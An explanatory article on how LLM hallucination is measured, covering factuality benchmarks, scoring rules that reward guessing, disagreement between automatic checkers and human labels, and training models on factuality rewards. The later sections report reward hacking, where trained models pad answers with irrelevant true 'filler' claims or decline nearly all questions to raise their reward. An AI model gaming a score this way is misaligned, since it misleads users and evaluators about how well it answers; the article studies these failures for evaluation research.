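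The choice of measure matters most when models differ in how often they decline to answer. The Day After AI's *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals* reports that OpenAI's o4-mini answered about 75% of SimpleQA questions wrongly, compared with about 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy. It declined only 1% of the questions, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
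|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 75% | 26% |
| Wrong, of attempts | 76% | 54% |
| Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | 99% | 33% |

On a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy alone, o4-mini would come first. Yet it gave nearly three times as many false answers.

### Benchmarks that test memory

SimpleQA Verified, from Google researchers, contains 1,000 short factual questions drawn from OpenAI's larger SimpleQA set. The researchers removed duplicates and faulty reference answers and balanced the topics. Models answer from memory, and an LLM judge compares each answer with the reference.

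The main score is the F1 described earlier. For C correct answers, A attempts and N questions, it simplifies to 2C / (N + A), so the model in the example above would score 2 × 60 / (100 + 80) = 0.67. A model scores higher by declining a question than by answering it wrongly.

AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, was published in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. It also tests memory without web search, so its results may not match those of a chatbot that looks things up. Artificial Analysis reports accuracy, a hallucination rate and an overall index:

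- Hallucination rate = wrong answers / all questions not answered correctly
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

The example model has a hallucination rate of 50% and an index of 40.

This rate can look alarming even for a model that knows a lot, because it covers only the questions the model didn't answer correctly. Aigazine reports that GPT-5.4 had an accuracy of about 50% and a hallucination rate of about 89%. The model therefore answered about 45% of all questions wrongly, not 89%. A model that got 90 of 100 questions right, got 9 wrong and declined one would still have a hallucination rate of 90%.

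*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports the newer 4.2% figure, from version 1.1 of this benchmark, for a Google model that was still unreleased in November 2026. It was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. If version 1.1 uses the same denominator, Gemini 4 Carbon gave false answers to 4.2% of the questions it did not answer correctly, which is at most about 2.3% of all questions. Without the accuracy requirement, a model could get a hallucination rate of 0% by declining every question.

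### Benchmarks that supply a document

FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind introduced in December 2024, measures faithfulness. A model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request and an instruction to use only that document. The 1,719 tasks cover fields such as medicine, law and finance, and Google DeepMind keeps about half private so that developers can't train on them.

The original version used three judges from different companies: Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This limits the influence of any judge that favours its own model family. The researchers chose the judges' prompts by comparing verdicts with human labels on a separate set of responses. Scoring has two stages:

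1. The judges decide whether the response adequately addresses the request. If it doesn't, it fails.
2. Each judge decides whether the document supports everything in the response that needs support. The final score is the average pass rate across the judges.

The first stage keeps a model from scoring well with evasive answers. If a user asks for the history of the Tarrow Bridge, "The document is about a bridge" contains no hallucination, but it doesn't give the history. Because inadequate answers also lower the score, 100% minus the score is not a hallucination rate. At launch, the best model scored 83.6%, and the remaining 16.4% included both unsupported claims and inadequate answers.

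Vectara, a company that sells AI search tools, runs a leaderboard of how often models hallucinate when summarising documents. Each model summarises a set of documents, and the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), a classifier that Vectara trained, scores each summary's consistency with its document from 0 to 1. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5, and one unsupported claim can be enough to make a summary count as hallucinated. Vectara separately lists the share of documents that each model agreed to summarise, so refusals don't lower the hallucination rate.

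Vectara's rates depend heavily on the documents being summarized. On the original set, mostly short news articles, GPT-5 hallucinated in 1.4% of summaries. In November 2025 Vectara switched to a larger set with longer and more technical documents, and the same model's rate rose above 10%. Part of the increase could come from the checker, since entailment models tend to make more mistakes on long or unfamiliar texts.

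### Does the scoring encourage guessing?

In September 2025, Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech argued that benchmarks help hallucination persist. Most leaderboards give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a probability p of guessing correctly, a guess earns p points on average and an abstention earns 0. Guessing therefore never scores worse on average than abstaining, so developers who optimise for these leaderboards will favour models that guess.

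Their remedy is to change the scoring of the benchmarks that developers already compete on. Adding more hallucination tests would not be enough, they argue, because the dominant leaderboards would still reward guessing. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

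which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points.

The same calculation shows how strongly other scores encourage guessing:

| Score | A guess helps if its chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0% |
| F1 on SimpleQA Verified, at a current score of 0.67 | 33% |
| Omniscience Index | 50% |
| Threshold of 75% | 75% |

As with F1@K, a guess raises F1 on average if its chance of being right is more than half the current score, so a weak model with an F1 of 0.2 benefits from any guess that is more than 10% likely to be right.

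*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to graded scores. WildBench, a benchmark of real user conversations, rates responses on a 10-point scale, which could give credit for admitting uncertainty. But its scoring guide suggests that "I don't know" would score lower than a fair answer with minor hallucinations. The paper adds that LLM judges can worsen the problem if they reward long and confident answers.

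*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists the argument about scoring alongside two explanations of hallucination from other researchers. One is a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match a computable standard of truth on every input. The proof is a limited objection to the scoring argument because it also counts a refusal as a failure to match the correct answer. A model that declines when it is unsure can avoid false statements without knowing everything.

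After their initial training, chatbots learn from human ratings of their responses, and people tend to prefer responses that agree with them. If raters also rate confident answers above admissions of ignorance, changing the benchmarks would remove only one incentive to guess.

AA-Omniscience's index subtracts a point for each wrong answer, yet GPT-5.4 still gave a wrong answer to most of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. Kalai and colleagues would expect this while accuracy dominates other leaderboards, but training on human ratings could produce the same behaviour. Gemini 4 Carbon had a much lower rate of such wrong answers and still answered a substantial share of questions correctly, though its result doesn't show whether Google achieved this by changing the scores it trained for.

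## Do the metrics agree with one another and with human annotators?

A hallucination rate usually comes from one metric, and another metric might give a very different rate for the same outputs. So several studies have run many metrics on one set of outputs and compared their results with human labels.

### Six metrics on the same responses

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six types of metric on four datasets. The study used 37 models from five families, with five decoding methods (rules for choosing each next word from a model's probabilities).

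The comparison with human labels uses existing responses from two of the datasets, Begin and HaluEval. Nobody labelled the responses of those 37 models by hand, so the number of models does not strengthen the agreement figures below. Begin has three sets of conversations in which older systems, such as GPT-2, reply using a given text. HaluEval contains correct responses and false ones that ChatGPT generated.

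The table covers six metrics:

- an LLM judge, which the paper calls GPT-4 but which was the smaller GPT-4o-mini
- Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue to recognise unfaithful responses
- Q², the question-answering method described earlier
- BERTScore between the response and the source text
- the consistency score from UniEval, a set of trained evaluators
- an ensemble that combines the other five statistically

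| Dataset | GPT-4 judge | Critic | Ensemble | Q² | BERTScore | UniEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin, CMU | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Begin, Topical-Chat | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Begin, Wizard of Wikipedia | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| HaluEval, questions | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
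| Average | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Average weighted F1 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Every row except the last mixes two measures. The figures for the judge and Critic are weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for hallucinated and sound responses in proportion to how common each kind is. The other four columns give the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every possible cut-off. Q²'s 0.68 therefore can't be compared directly with Critic's 0.67. On weighted F1, Q² scores only 0.57.

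The LLM judge has the highest average on either reading, but it leads on only two of the five datasets. Critic does well on Begin's conversations, which resemble the data it was trained on, and poorly on HaluEval.

### A metric that flags everything

Weighted F1 can also make a useless metric look good. In Begin's CMU set, about 83% of the responses are hallucinations. UniEval's consistency score flagged 2,949 of the 2,950 responses and still had a weighted F1 of 0.75.

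Suppose that 83 of 100 responses are hallucinations and a program flags all 100:

- For hallucinated responses, precision is 0.83 and recall is 1, so F1 = 2 × 0.83 / 1.83 = 0.91.
- For sound responses, F1 is 0, because the program never accepts one.
- Weighted F1 = 0.83 × 0.91 + 0.17 × 0 = 0.75.

Balanced accuracy for the same program would be 50% and kappa would be 0, so either measure would expose the problem.

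The ensemble also flagged all but one response in both the CMU and Topical-Chat sets. Flagging every response in Topical-Chat gives a weighted F1 of 0.74, which is higher than the GPT-4 judge's 0.71 and equal to Critic's score. On these two sets, only the judge's 0.84 on CMU is clearly better than no checking.

### Why the metrics rank responses differently

Kulkarni and colleagues also measured whether the metrics ranked responses in the same order, and found mostly weak correlations. On Begin, UniEval's consistency score had a moderate negative correlation with the GPT-4 judge. BERTScore and UniEval were right about the same responses more than 80% of the time on CMU and Topical-Chat, but only because both flagged nearly every response.

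Some disagreements arise because the metrics measure different things. Google's Gemma models often declined to answer. A refusal shares little wording or meaning with the source, so BERTScore rated it poorly, while Critic and the judge rated it well because it contained nothing false. The judge was also instructed to count an answer as a hallucination if it went beyond the accepted answers, even when it was fully consistent with them.

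The choice of metric can change the conclusion about whether larger models hallucinate less. Larger models did better on some metrics and no better, or even worse, on others. The effect of decoding was more consistent. On most metrics, models hallucinated less when decoding favoured the most probable text than when it picked words partly at random. This finding is more credible because the metrics that agree on it have different weaknesses.

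### A comparison with newer judges

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. In 2026, Valjakka and colleagues, whose 300 answers from Llama-3-8B illustrated the error measures at the start, compared metrics on 900 answers from three small models. They included seven LLM judges, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran the judges with two sets of instructions, while the other metrics compared each answer with the reference. The table gives the range of kappas with human labels across the three small models.

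| Metric | Told to check support from the reference | Told to look for factual errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69–0.74 | 0.71–0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02–0.31 | 0.62–0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19–0.53 | 0.63–0.77 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.23–0.37 | 0.22–0.47 |
| BERTScore, tuned cut-off | 0.32–0.49 | – |
| ROUGE-L, tuned cut-off | 0.35–0.47 | – |
| Entailment model, cut-off 0.5 | 0.03–0.05 | – |

The human labels record factual errors, so the first column partly measures a mismatch of criteria. Under that column's instructions, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of the 300 answers from Mistral-7B, although people found only 153 hallucinations. Its labels were almost as uninformative as flagging every answer. Claude Opus 4.7 had nearly the same kappas under both sets of instructions, apparently because it read the ambiguous wording more leniently. Using a stronger judge therefore doesn't guarantee that the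 labels measure what the evaluator intended.

Extra detail in the answers caused many of the false positives. When Valjakka and colleagues removed it from a set of answers, the false positive rate under the support instructions fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

Judges that looked for factual errors mostly agreed with one another. ROUGE-L, BERTScore and the entailment model agreed only weakly with the other methods. Nearly all the entailment model's errors were false alarms, while ROUGE-L mostly missed hallucinations. False alarms were the main problem in the ROUGE study described earlier, but that study used a cut-off of 0.3, compared with tuned cut-offs of 0.03 to 0.07 here.

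### Equal accuracy, different errors

Two checkers can have the same accuracy and still flag different claims. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) studied five checkers on LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark built for MiniCheck. The two best were a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model, with an average balanced accuracy of 77.4%, and GPT-4 Turbo, with 76.2%.

Godbole and Jia measured how much the two checkers' flags overlap by dividing the number of claims that both flagged by the number that at least one flagged. For example, if each checker flags 100 claims and they share 60, the overlap is 60/140, or 43%. The overlap they found was below 50% on 5 of 14 datasets and below 65% on 9. A developer who reads the flagged claims to learn what a model gets wrong could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the checker.

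The two checkers also make different kinds of mistakes. MiniCheck did worst on ExpertQA, a dataset of answers to experts' questions. On that dataset, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of supported claims and caught 53% of unsupported ones. MiniCheck's figures were nearly the reverse, so the two had the same balanced accuracy. If 20% of a model's claims were unsupported, GPT-4 Turbo would flag about 36% of the model's claims and MiniCheck about 51%.

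Errors in estimated hallucination rates can be larger for whole responses than for individual claims. On one set of interview summaries, all five checkers had a balanced accuracy between 68% and 72%. GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by up to 12.9 percentage points and the share of summaries with an unsupported claim by up to 29.8 points, depending on which model wrote the summaries. Two smaller MiniCheck models overestimated the rates on the same summaries.

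The checkers were somewhat better at ranking models. GPT-4 Turbo misjudged 26% of the pairs of models and MiniCheck 20%, either by reporting a difference where the human labels showed no reliable one or by missing a real one. No checker reversed a statistically reliable difference. However, the datasets contain few examples per model, so most pairs could not be ranked reliably.

All five checkers relied heavily on word overlap with the source. In summaries and long answers that copied most of their words from the source, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims. They also rejected many supported claims that used different words, which penalises a model for paraphrasing well.

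### Hard cases and new questions

Checkers do much worse on cases chosen to be difficult. To build FaithBench, Bao and colleagues looked for passages whose summaries five popular detectors disagreed about, and had experts label 660 summaries. The best checker they tested, GPT-4 Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 58%, and most of the others were between 50% and 56%.

Part of this result follows from how the summaries were selected. When five detectors split three to two on a summary, either 60% or 40% of them are right, so their average accuracy on such cases must be close to 50%. Selection doesn't explain the whole result, because GPT-4 Turbo and MiniCheck also did poorly, and neither was used to choose the summaries.

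The treatment of borderline cases also affects measured agreement. FaithBench has a "questionable" label for summaries on which reasonable people might differ, and Bao and colleagues counted these as hallucinations. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) excluded both questionable summaries and those with benign additions. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was then 62.5% with nearly the same prompt, compared with 56.3% in the original test. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 68.8% with a different prompt.

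Showing the judge how people had labelled similar cases helped more. For each summary, Tamber and colleagues gave o3-mini nine other summaries of the same article with the experts' labels and notes, and its balanced accuracy rose to 84.0%. This works for a fixed benchmark, but someone who checks summaries of new documents has no such labels or notes. The improved judge still gave mixed results on borderline cases, flagging 38 of the 67 questionable summaries and accepting the other 29.

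New questions can cause a similar drop. In *Halluscoring 2026*, the competition on Arabic question answering, the winning system for unseen questions had an AUROC of 0.94 on the development set and 0.77 on the test set. The development set drew on two collections of questions, but the test set drew on only one of them, whose creators had kept questions that reliably lead models to hallucinate. The rules barred systems from searching for evidence, so the result applies to classifiers that work from the question and answer alone.

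### Errors in the human labels

All these scores assume that the human labels are right. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested that assumption on 1,749 claims from 14 benchmarks, including the 11 datasets in the current version of LLM-AggreFact. Checking every label by hand would have taken too long, so they selected cases with language models:

1. Four language models judged every claim. If at least one disagreed with the human label, the claim stayed in the pool.
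2. Three LLM judges assessed the dissenting model's reasoning. Only claims with three positive assessments went on to people.
3. Two of the researchers examined each of the remaining 344 claims along with the model's reasoning.

The researchers concluded that 117 labels were wrong, 159 claims were ambiguous and the models were wrong in the other 68 cases. Wrong labels and ambiguous claims together make up about 16% of the 1,749 claims. That percentage doesn't apply to the original benchmarks, because the researchers had filtered out claims that seemed impossible to verify and balanced the labels.

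Whether a source supports an ambiguous claim often depends on what the reader knows or how precise a number has to be. In one case, the summary and the article used different nicknames for the football club Manchester United, "Red Devils" and "United". A reader who doesn't follow football could reasonably call the claim unsupported. A claim that the 412-metre Tarrow Bridge is 400 metres long is also ambiguous, because it is wrong as an exact measurement but acceptable as a round figure.

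Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous claims changed the ranking of nine checkers. MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth, and OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. MiniCheck's score did improve, from 73.4 to 81.2, but o1's rose more, from 72.7 to 85.4. (The measure is macro F1, the plain average of the F1 for supported and unsupported claims.)

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) re-examined two older sets of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked every summary, and two of the researchers reviewed cases where the models and the original label did not all agree.

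| | QAGS-C | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 235 | 1,600 |
| Disputed cases reviewed | 41 | 100 |
| Original label "hallucination" | 24 | 39 |
| Reviewed label "hallucination" | 34 (83%) | 73 (73%) |
| Labels changed | 22 | 78 |
| GPT-5 Mini accuracy, before and after | 86.0%, 90.2% | 88.7%, about 91.0% |
| Gemini accuracy, before and after | 87.7%, 96.2% | 86.9%, about 90.7% |

The original-label counts and the numbers of changed labels can be calculated from the percentages the researchers report. The SummEval accuracies are estimates, because they reviewed only the first 100 of 242 disputes and assumed the rest would turn out the same way.

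Atasoy and colleagues infer that language models detect subtle errors that the original annotators missed. That is plausible, since a model can identify the exact words that lack support. But the reviewers saw the models' explanations before deciding, which may have influenced them. When the reviewers could not agree, a vote among five labels decided the outcome, and two of those labels came from the models under test.

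The two reviews also moved the labels in opposite directions. The review of QAGS-C and SummEval added hallucination labels, while Seo and colleagues changed "unsupported" to "supported" more often than the reverse, including for the news summaries in their sample. Both reviews could be right, since the samples differ, but the same pattern would appear if one group of reviewers applied a stricter standard of support than the other.

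### Why human agreement varies

Human agreement ranges from almost perfect to poor, depending on the task:

| Annotated material | What the annotators worked from | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic answers, *Halluscoring 2026* | Verified answers and supporting evidence | Kappa 0.94–0.98 |
| General-knowledge answers, Valjakka and colleagues | Reference answer, with outside sources if needed | Kappa 0.81 |
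| FaithBench, clear cases | Source passage, then discussion | Alpha 0.75 |
| FaithBench, with questionable cases as a separate class | Source passage, then discussion | Alpha 0.58 |
| Disputed benchmark claims, Seo and colleagues | Document and a model's reasoning | 52.4% of cases, before revision |

The last figure isn't corrected for chance, and the FaithBench and benchmark claims were selected to be difficult, so the rows are only roughly comparable. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, puts typical human agreement on the faithfulness and factual correctness of summaries at an alpha of 0.4 to 0.7.

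Annotators have much less room to disagree when they are given a verified answer. One Arabic question asks when the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University. The verified answer is that he graduated from the University of Damascus in 1945. A model that answers "In 1945" has the right year but accepts the false premise, so its answer is labeled "hallucination". Without the verified answer, one annotator might have checked only the year while another looked up the university.

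Agreement falls as the labels become more detailed, even when the evidence stays the same. In the competition's second collection of questions, kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer was hallucinated, 0.86 for the broad type of hallucination and 0.80 for the detailed type.

Summaries are harder to annotate because the annotator has to find the relevant passage and decide how much inference to allow. In FaithBench's first round, when annotators worked alone, alpha was as low as 0 for some of the material. Discussion raised it considerably, partly because colleagues pointed out errors that even experts had missed. People may also judge a whole summary differently from its parts. *Averaging Bias* (2026) argues that human labels for whole summaries don't match the results of checking each sentence.

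High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are true, because annotators who work from the same mistaken answer will make the same errors.

### When models choose which labels to review

Checking only the labels that a model disputes saves a lot of work but, as in the study of impossible coding requests, misses the errors that the model and the annotators share. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 labels, of which 100 are wrong. A model judges 850 cases correctly, and 60 of its 150 mistakes match a wrong human label.

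| | Before review | After perfect review of disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 900 | 940 |
| Model's measured accuracy | 87% | 91% |
| Model's true accuracy | 85% | 85% |

Reviewers look at the 130 cases where the model and the label differ, and correct the 40 labels that are wrong. This improves the labels but moves the model's measured accuracy further from its true accuracy, because the 40 corrected cases now count as successes and the 60 cases where the model and the label are both wrong still do. With perfect reviewers, measured accuracy always exceeds true accuracy by the share of cases in which the model and the original label are both wrong.

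This kind of review can also favour some checkers over others. Seo and colleagues did not rank the four models that selected the claims, which removes the most direct advantage. However, o1 comes from the same developer as two of those models and may make the same mistakes. If MiniCheck correctly rejected a label that all four models accepted, nobody reviewed the label, and MiniCheck's answer was counted as an error.

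The selection probably also explains why o1 had a macro F1 of only 9.4 on the ambiguous claims, while the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B had 13.5 and MiniCheck had 30.9. Seo and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks follow different conventions for ambiguous cases. But a claim could enter this group only if a leading language model's answer had differed from its label, so models that reason in similar ways were bound to score badly.

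Reviewing a random sample of the undisputed cases would catch some of the shared mistakes. In the invented benchmark, a sample of 200 of the 870 undisputed cases would contain about 14 shared mistakes. The reviewers should not see the original label or the model's explanation, since in a shared mistake both point to the same wrong answer.

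## What happens when a model is trained to score well on these metrics?

Developers can also train a model on a hallucination metric by rewarding responses that score well. The model then learns to do whatever raises the score. Factual precision goes up when the model makes fewer false claims, but it can also go up when the model writes less, keeps to safe generalities or adds true statements that don't answer the question.

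### From a score to a training signal

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained a model on VeriScore, which checks each claim by web search. They tried both common ways of turning such a score into a training signal.

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt. The researchers sampled ten responses to each prompt, scored them and picked the two with the largest gap in precision. Training then reduces

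loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋))]).

y₊ is the better response and y₋ is the worse one. π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives response y, and π₀(y) is the starting model's probability. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can move from the starting model. The loss falls as the better response gains probability relative to the worse one.

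The more accurate response in a pair is often the shorter one, because leaving out false claims shortens a text. A model trained on such pairs could therefore learn just to write less. To prevent this, the researchers kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 10%.

DPO uses a fixed set of pairs. In online reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new responses during training, and a program scores them straight away. The researchers used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which repeats these steps:

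1. The model writes four responses to one prompt.
2. A program gives each response a reward.
3. The program subtracts the group's average from each reward.
4. Training makes responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

If the four rewards are 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the average is 0.6, and subtracting it from each reward gives −0.2, −0.1, 0 and 0.3. Only the last response becomes more likely.

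Online training needs a fast checker, and the original VeriScore took about two minutes per response. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel, though the checker alone occupied 32 high-end graphics processors.

### Why precision is not enough

Because precision doesn't measure what a response leaves out, a model can raise its reward by writing very little. Also rewarding the number of supported claims would discourage short answers, but not irrelevant ones. A model that recited the same accurate Wikipedia article for every question would score well on both measures.

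Something close to this happened in an early experiment. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model responded that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. Those facts are filler claims, meaning that evidence supports them but they don't address the question.

Chen and colleagues therefore designed a reward with three parts:

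reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW.

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. W is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the response to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance, and the weights λ and μ set the importance of the last two. A response in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

The original response about the Tarrow Bridge has two supported claims out of four, so its precision term is 2/5 = 0.40. Adding the four trivial facts that earlier raised its factual precision to 6/8 would raise this term to 6/9 = 0.67. With μ at 0.1, the value the researchers used, a judge's penalty for the padding could subtract at most 0.1, so the padded response would still score higher.

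The table shows the results of training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different versions of the reward. The figures are averages over six sets of prompts. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's response to the original model's, so 50% means no change.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
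| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The reward for precision and detail produces the highest VeriScore precision of the five but the lowest win rate. When the researchers read the responses, they found that the model had added general, correct statements that had little to do with the question.

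The reward for precision alone did not make responses less detailed, perhaps because its denominator includes an extra 1. With that 1, a response with a single supported claim scores only 0.5, while one with nine supported claims scores 0.9.

The relevance term brought the win rate back above 50% but lowered precision by 1.6 points. The researchers chose this version as their main model, so their headline result, a gain of 23.1 points in precision, comes from a reward without the detail term.

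DPO reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but a win rate of only 37.8%. The DPO pairs ignored relevance, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of training online rather than offline. Online training without the relevance term had a win rate of 43.5%, so about two thirds of the gap between DPO and the main model appeared only when the relevance term was added.

### Five methods rebuilt

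Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, rebuilt this method, which they call FactGRPO, along with four others:

| Method | Training | What earns a good score |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME (2024) | Preference pairs | Factual precision on factual requests, following instructions on others |
| FactAlign (2024) | Responses and sentences labelled good or bad | An F1@100 above the model's own average, and supported sentences |
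| KnowRL (2026) | Online | A correct short answer (+2) or an abstention (+1), plus points for format and accurate reasoning |
| FAITH (2026) | Online | A short answer or refusal that fits what the model seems to know |
| FactGRPO | Online | Precision and relevance |

They first tried to repeat each method's published results in its original setting, but none reproduced completely. FLAME again produced more accurate biographies than ordinary preference training, but by 2.6 points instead of the published 5.6. The FLAME paper had also reported no loss of helpfulness, with a win rate of 51.2% against ordinary training, but the rebuilt version's win rate was only 37.7%. FLAME's reward models were never released, so the rebuilt version used substitutes, which may explain part of the difference.

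FactAlign's released model scored 2.7 points higher on F1@100 than its starting model. Amatya and colleagues trained a smaller model themselves, without the general-purpose data in the original recipe, and its score fell by 2.6 points.

KnowRL's published gain reproduced, with the released model's accuracy on SimpleQA rising from 2.0% to 5.7%, but this accuracy counts only the questions the model answered. The starting model answered 449 of 500 questions and got 9 right, while the trained model answered 35 and got 2 right. False answers fell from 440 to 33, which is a real reduction in hallucination, but the model achieved it by declining 93% of the questions.

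The reward explains why. If the model has a probability p of being right, an answer earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average, and an abstention earns 1. Answering therefore earns more than abstaining only if p is above two thirds. When Amatya and colleagues trained with the learning rate in the released code, or without the preparatory training on examples, the model ended up abstaining at least 97% of the time.

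### The common benchmark

The five papers had used different models, prompts and metrics, so Amatya and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and tested the resulting models in the same way. They used VeriScore to check biographies and responses to Alpaca-Fact, a set of factual requests, and GPT-4o to grade short answers to TruthfulQA and SimpleQA. The last column below is calculated from the published shares of correct answers and abstentions.

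| Method | Claims per biography | Precision, biographies | Precision, Alpaca-Fact | Correct, TruthfulQA | Wrong, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 35.1% | 61.8% | 41.6% | 15.4% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 62.1% | 42.4% | 11.7% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 59.8% | 43.5% | 15.5% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 58.2% | 40.3% | 14.6% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 62.4% | 23.1% | 53.4% |
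| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 10.1% | 17.0% | 95.1% |

No method gave a substantial gain over the untrained model. FAITH had high precision on biographies because its responses were only a few words long and contained less than one claim on average. It had learned from question sets with very short reference answers, and it answered biography prompts in the same style.

FactGRPO more than tripled the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA, mainly because the model stopped declining to answer questions. This change came from the training stage before reinforcement learning, not from the reward. In that stage, FactGRPO trains the model on example responses with long written reasoning, and 53.0% of the answers were already wrong after it.

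The only other significant improvement was small. After Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims, FactGRPO's F1@20 on biographies was 0.342, compared with 0.325 for the untrained model. The difference was no longer significant when K was 23 instead of 20.

### Filler claims

Amatya and colleagues identified filler by having a language model label each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the prompt. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained at least one filler claim. When asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, the model wrote that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do. That response scored 0.93 on the reward's precision term, close to its maximum. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple in China and scored 0.84.

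They conclude that the model exploits the reward. The examples show that filler raises the reward, but the totals don't show that training produced more filler. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision on biographies by 4.1 points for FactGRPO and 6.8 points for the untrained model. On Alpaca-Fact, precision fell more for FactGRPO, by 15.3 points compared with 12.7 for the untrained model.

### An audit of VeriScore

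The same study examined how far VeriScore's results depend on choices that have nothing to do with the model under test.

The choice of evidence had the largest effect. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for every method that wrote full responses. The untrained model dropped from 35.1% to 14.0%. The Wikipedia passages supported only about two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. The ranking also changed, with FLAME and FactGRPO moving from just below the untrained model to above it. Changing the evidence can therefore shift precision by almost as much as the entire gain Chen and colleagues reported from training.

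The choice of K also affects the score, because VeriScore's K depends on which models are being compared. The same biographies from the untrained model had F1@K scores ranging from 0.331 to 0.442, depending on which of five sets of models determined K. Claim extraction added further noise, as two runs on the same responses produced identical lists of claims less than half the time.

Two of the researchers then checked 300 claims by hand without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They judged that 24 were not claims at all. Elsewhere in the results, for example, VeriScore marked a bare song title as supported. The two researchers agreed on 78% of the claims (a kappa of 0.50). Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected.

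VeriScore's precision is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. These percentages leave out claims the annotators disagreed on, which were probably the hardest, so VeriScore's accuracy on all claims may be lower. If a reward has the same bias, it penalises a model for many true claims, perhaps most often for obscure facts that a web search doesn't turn up.

The labels for relevance had a similar bias. The annotators agreed with the language model on 99% of the claims it had kept as relevant but only 55% of those it had removed. The true amount of filler is therefore smaller than the filter's estimate.

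### What the two studies leave open

The rebuilt version of FactGRPO only partly tests the original. Amatya and colleagues ran 400 of about 3,700 training steps and trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights, whereas the original training updated the whole model. The average reward barely rose, from 0.704 to 0.718, so the model had hardly begun to learn what the reward favours. They also trained each method only once, on one 8-billion-parameter model. Larger models or longer training could give different results.

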